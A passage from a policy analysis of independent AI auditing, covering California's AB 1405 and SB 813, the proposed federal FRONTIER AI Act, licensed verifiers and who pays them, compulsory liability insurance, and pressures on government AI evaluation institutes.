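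Earlier versions would also have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing one that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The legislature's summary of the final act mentions neither ban, but it describes a general ban on relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair independence. The general ban may well cover an auditor who left the company a month earlier, but someone will have to judge each case, which the 12-month rule would have made unnecessary.

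AB 1405 also forbids auditors from retaliating against their own staff for whistleblowing. This gives some protection to a junior tester whose boss suppresses a finding, but it doesn't protect the audit firm from a developer that takes its business elsewhere.

### Federal schemes in the United States

In the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September 2026, AI companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check that the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board oversees the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both comply with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter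 qualifications, but the lack of definitions also matters to people who are not its customers.

The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, a stricter proposal introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to have organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce assess them every six months. It had not become law by October, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. An earlier discussion draft would have protected the assessors from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Such immunity would help an evaluator whose honest report costs a developer billions, but it would also protect a careless one. It would not stop either from losing the next contract.

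### Lobbying over the criteria

Fixed criteria leave a developer less to gain from lobbying its evaluator, but the developer can lobby whoever writes the criteria instead. Suppose a developer expects 20 evaluations before anyone revises the rules, and each lenient verdict is worth $2 million to it. Persuading whoever sets the pass mark could be worth $40 million if the developer would otherwise have failed every time. Four rivals in the same position would each gain as much, so all five have a reason to lobby through a trade association.

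Moving the argument to the drafting stage still has advantages. Nobody knows yet which future model will fall just short of the pass mark, and opponents can compare successive drafts of a law but seldom see an evaluator's drafts. The main disadvantage is that a mistake in the law affects every later verdict until somebody corrects it.

#### How California's bill changed

The California bill SB 813 went through several very different versions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a version in which a seven-member commission would write the state's AI safety standards. Two members would come from businesses that develop or use AI. Academia, civil society and workers would have one seat each, and the attorney general and the head of the accountancy board would hold the other two.

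The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not master fields as different as health care and cybersecurity. It also complained that the bill did not clearly let the public comment on the standards or courts review them. The advocacy group Encode wanted the legislature to choose some of the members so that the governor could not dominate the commission, and the bill's author agreed to add two such seats.

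The act the governor signed in September has no commission. The agency will consider existing standards and convene working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Workers and civil society lost their guaranteed seats, and the agency only has to consult them "as appropriate". The protection Encode had won disappeared with the commission, because the agency is part of the executive branch, which the governor leads.

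The final text suits the Chamber better than the July version, but this does not prove that the Chamber caused the change. The committee itself had suggested working groups, and a new commission would have cost money. Engineers who know how a test can fail are also useful when the state chooses its criteria. Competing companies may expose a rule that favours one of them, but they are less likely to object to a rule that is too easy for all of them.

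California legislators had already removed independent audit requirements from two other bills, SB 53 on frontier developers and SB 243 on companion chatbots, before passing them. When trade associations opposed AB 1405 in 2025, they wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards. This was largely true, but as an argument against compulsory audits it is partly circular, because few people will train as auditors if no one has to hire them. SB 813 and AB 1405 begin to address this problem by defining the profession first.

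#### Consultation, private influence and capture

The Chamber's letter and Uuk's recommendations are both attempts to influence criteria, and opponents can reply to both. They have no such chance with a private briefing, or with a clause that a lawmaker copies from a company without saying so. California's working groups could be only partly open to reply. The agency must report their findings to the legislature, but the act does not require it to record which company argued for which criterion. Publishing submissions and a list of meetings would fix most of this problem with little effort.

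OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, but this is weak evidence of regulatory capture, in which lawmakers or officials come to serve the industry they oversee. A company may support a bill because it agrees with it, already does most of what it requires, or fears something stricter. Large companies sometimes back rules that burden small rivals, but the Illinois audits do not apply to developers with revenue below $500 million. Better evidence would be a clause that a developer requested in private and that lawmakers adopted without a good public reason. The rule that gives the state only a redacted report would be worth investigating, but no source cited here identifies who proposed it.

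Anthropic's proposals show how hard it is to infer a company's motives. In June 2026 it published a framework for federal law, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. The framework would require developers to engage independent evaluators, who would publish a review of each risk report, including whether its redactions were appropriate. Evaluators would generally be free to publish what they liked, as long as they protected confidential information. In October, according to Reuters' sources, Anthropic was seeking strict editorial control over what its own evaluators could publish, but the company disputed that account.

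Even if the account is right, Anthropic may have been sincere in June. A developer that opens its records when its rivals don't gives them an advantage, while a law would bind every developer. But a developer can also propose a rule it expects never to pass.

Kalkar and colleagues also criticise Anthropic's draft bill, which would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. They object that such thresholds leave out the more common harms of AI and let developers decide what evaluation is for. A high threshold is defensible for a step as drastic as blocking a product, but it is a poor guide to what evaluators should look for, since a model that unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants would never reach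 it.

### Licensed verifiers and who hires them

SB 813 and the FRONTIER AI Act both use what the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets". The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a low risk of helping anyone make a biological weapon, and licenses private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. These verifiers compete for developers' business. Supporters argue that officials understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that rules written in advance soon become outdated, whereas private verifiers could keep their methods current.

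AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers. A strict verifier could then lose customers to a lenient one. Skreta and Veldkamp's model of ratings shopping supports this concern.

The essay also describes an earlier version of SB 813 that would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits. It reports that the bill failed, but CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that it became law on 9 September. The law does not include the shield, and its removal probably made gaming less attractive. A certificate that blocks lawsuits could be worth billions to a developer, far more than one that a court only takes into account, as in California.

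Supporters can reply that a licence gives the verifier something to lose. California's agency must have procedures for suspending or ending a designation on grounds that include conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and poor records. For a small verifier, losing the designation could be worse than losing a client. But the threat deters lenient reports only if the agency can detect them, and a lenient report looks much like an accurate report on a safe model. To tell them apart, the agency would need to repeat some of the tests, as the independent technical staff did in Gujarat.

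A more complete reply is to keep the licence and change who does the hiring. Anthropic's framework suggests government money or pooled funding, and Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate the payer from the evaluator. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and might benefit from a larger market, but their proposals would restrain evaluators as well as developers:

1. The verifier writes a plan before testing, which states the question, the methods and the information it needs.
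2. A public body decides whether its requests for information are proportionate.
3. If the developer objects, it has to suggest an alternative, and an independent arbitrator makes a binding decision.
4. The verifier reports what passed, what failed and what it could not assess.
5. The developer can dispute a finding, and a panel of other verifiers gives an opinion on technical disagreements.

The verifier would report what it could not assess, so that a developer could not pass simply because evidence was missing. The public body and the company would receive the full report, while everyone else would get a statement of the result and its limits.

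The scheme has two drawbacks. It requires an arbitrator, a panel, a fund and a licensing body in a field that has trouble staffing the evaluations themselves. It also gives the licensing body discretion over which requests are proportionate, so developers would lobby that body. An arbitrator that publishes its decisions would build up precedents, leaving less to argue about in later cases.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

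AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. The developer would still deal with a private company, but an insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay claims with its own money, unlike a lenient verifier, which keeps its fee after an accident.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage, and safeguards that cost $6 million a year would halve that chance. If an insurer covers all the damage and charges only the expected loss, adding the safeguards cuts the developer's annual premium from $20 million to $10 million. The developer saves $10 million by spending $6 million, so it adds them, and no regulator has to specify which safeguards.

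If the policy covers only the first $500 million, the premium falls from $5 million to $2.5 million, and the safeguards no longer pay for themselves. Insurance may therefore work least well for the catastrophes that worry lawmakers most, because no insurer can cover unlimited damage. An insurer also pays only for harm that a court would blame on the developer, and it can be hard to prove that a model's advice led to a particular attack.

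When accidents are rare, an insurer's mistakes in judging risk also take a long time to show. At a 1% annual risk, there is an 82% chance of no accident in 20 years. An insurer that charges half the proper premium could win customers for two decades before anyone noticed the mistake, and the managers who set the price might have retired by then. The insurance company AIG had money at stake when it sold protection on CDOs before 2008, but it still needed a government rescue when the CDOs lost value.

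Insurers would still need someone to test the models, so the two proposals can work together. An insurer could hire a licensed verifier, which would answer to a client that loses money if the verifier misses a danger. The law could require the insurer to publish a summary of the findings, since it might otherwise treat them as a commercial secret. The government would still have to decide what risk is acceptable for damage beyond what insurance can cover.

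### Government evaluators

A government institute can test models without a fee from the developer, but it may still depend on the developer's goodwill for access. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Despite its public funding, the institute got no more time than Apollo, a nonprofit. If the institute criticises a developer harshly, it also risks receiving that developer's next model later or not at all.

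Legal authority to request information helps, but does not guarantee that the information will be usable. Kalkar and colleagues cite an audit of software used by Michigan's unemployment agency. The agency relied on an outside company for its data and could not provide credible, complete records in time when the state's auditor general asked for them. An AI institute with a right of access would also need a deadline for compliance and a penalty for missing it.

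Politicians can also change what an institute examines. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement also included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. In June the US Department of Commerce renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

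Elected governments are entitled to set priorities, and neither change is evidence that a minister altered a test result. But a new mandate can remove an awkward subject from testing without anyone altering a report. A government that buys a developer's products, or wants its investment, has a reason to avoid some subjects. A government in dispute with a developer could instead demand harsher tests. The FRONTIER AI Act would extend the government's power over testing by letting the Commerce Department license private evaluators as well.

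Secrecy makes pressure on evaluators harder to detect. AGORA's catalogue entry for a 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, lists classified benchmarking of AI models among the order's measures. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. They objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to those models.

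Test questions about weapons may need to stay classified, but the whole framework does not. The government could publish who decides what to test, how it chooses the developers and what happens after a bad result. A developer that takes part in the reviews will learn much of this anyway. If the framework stays confidential, the companies under review will know how to argue for a better verdict without the public knowing that the verdict was open to argument.
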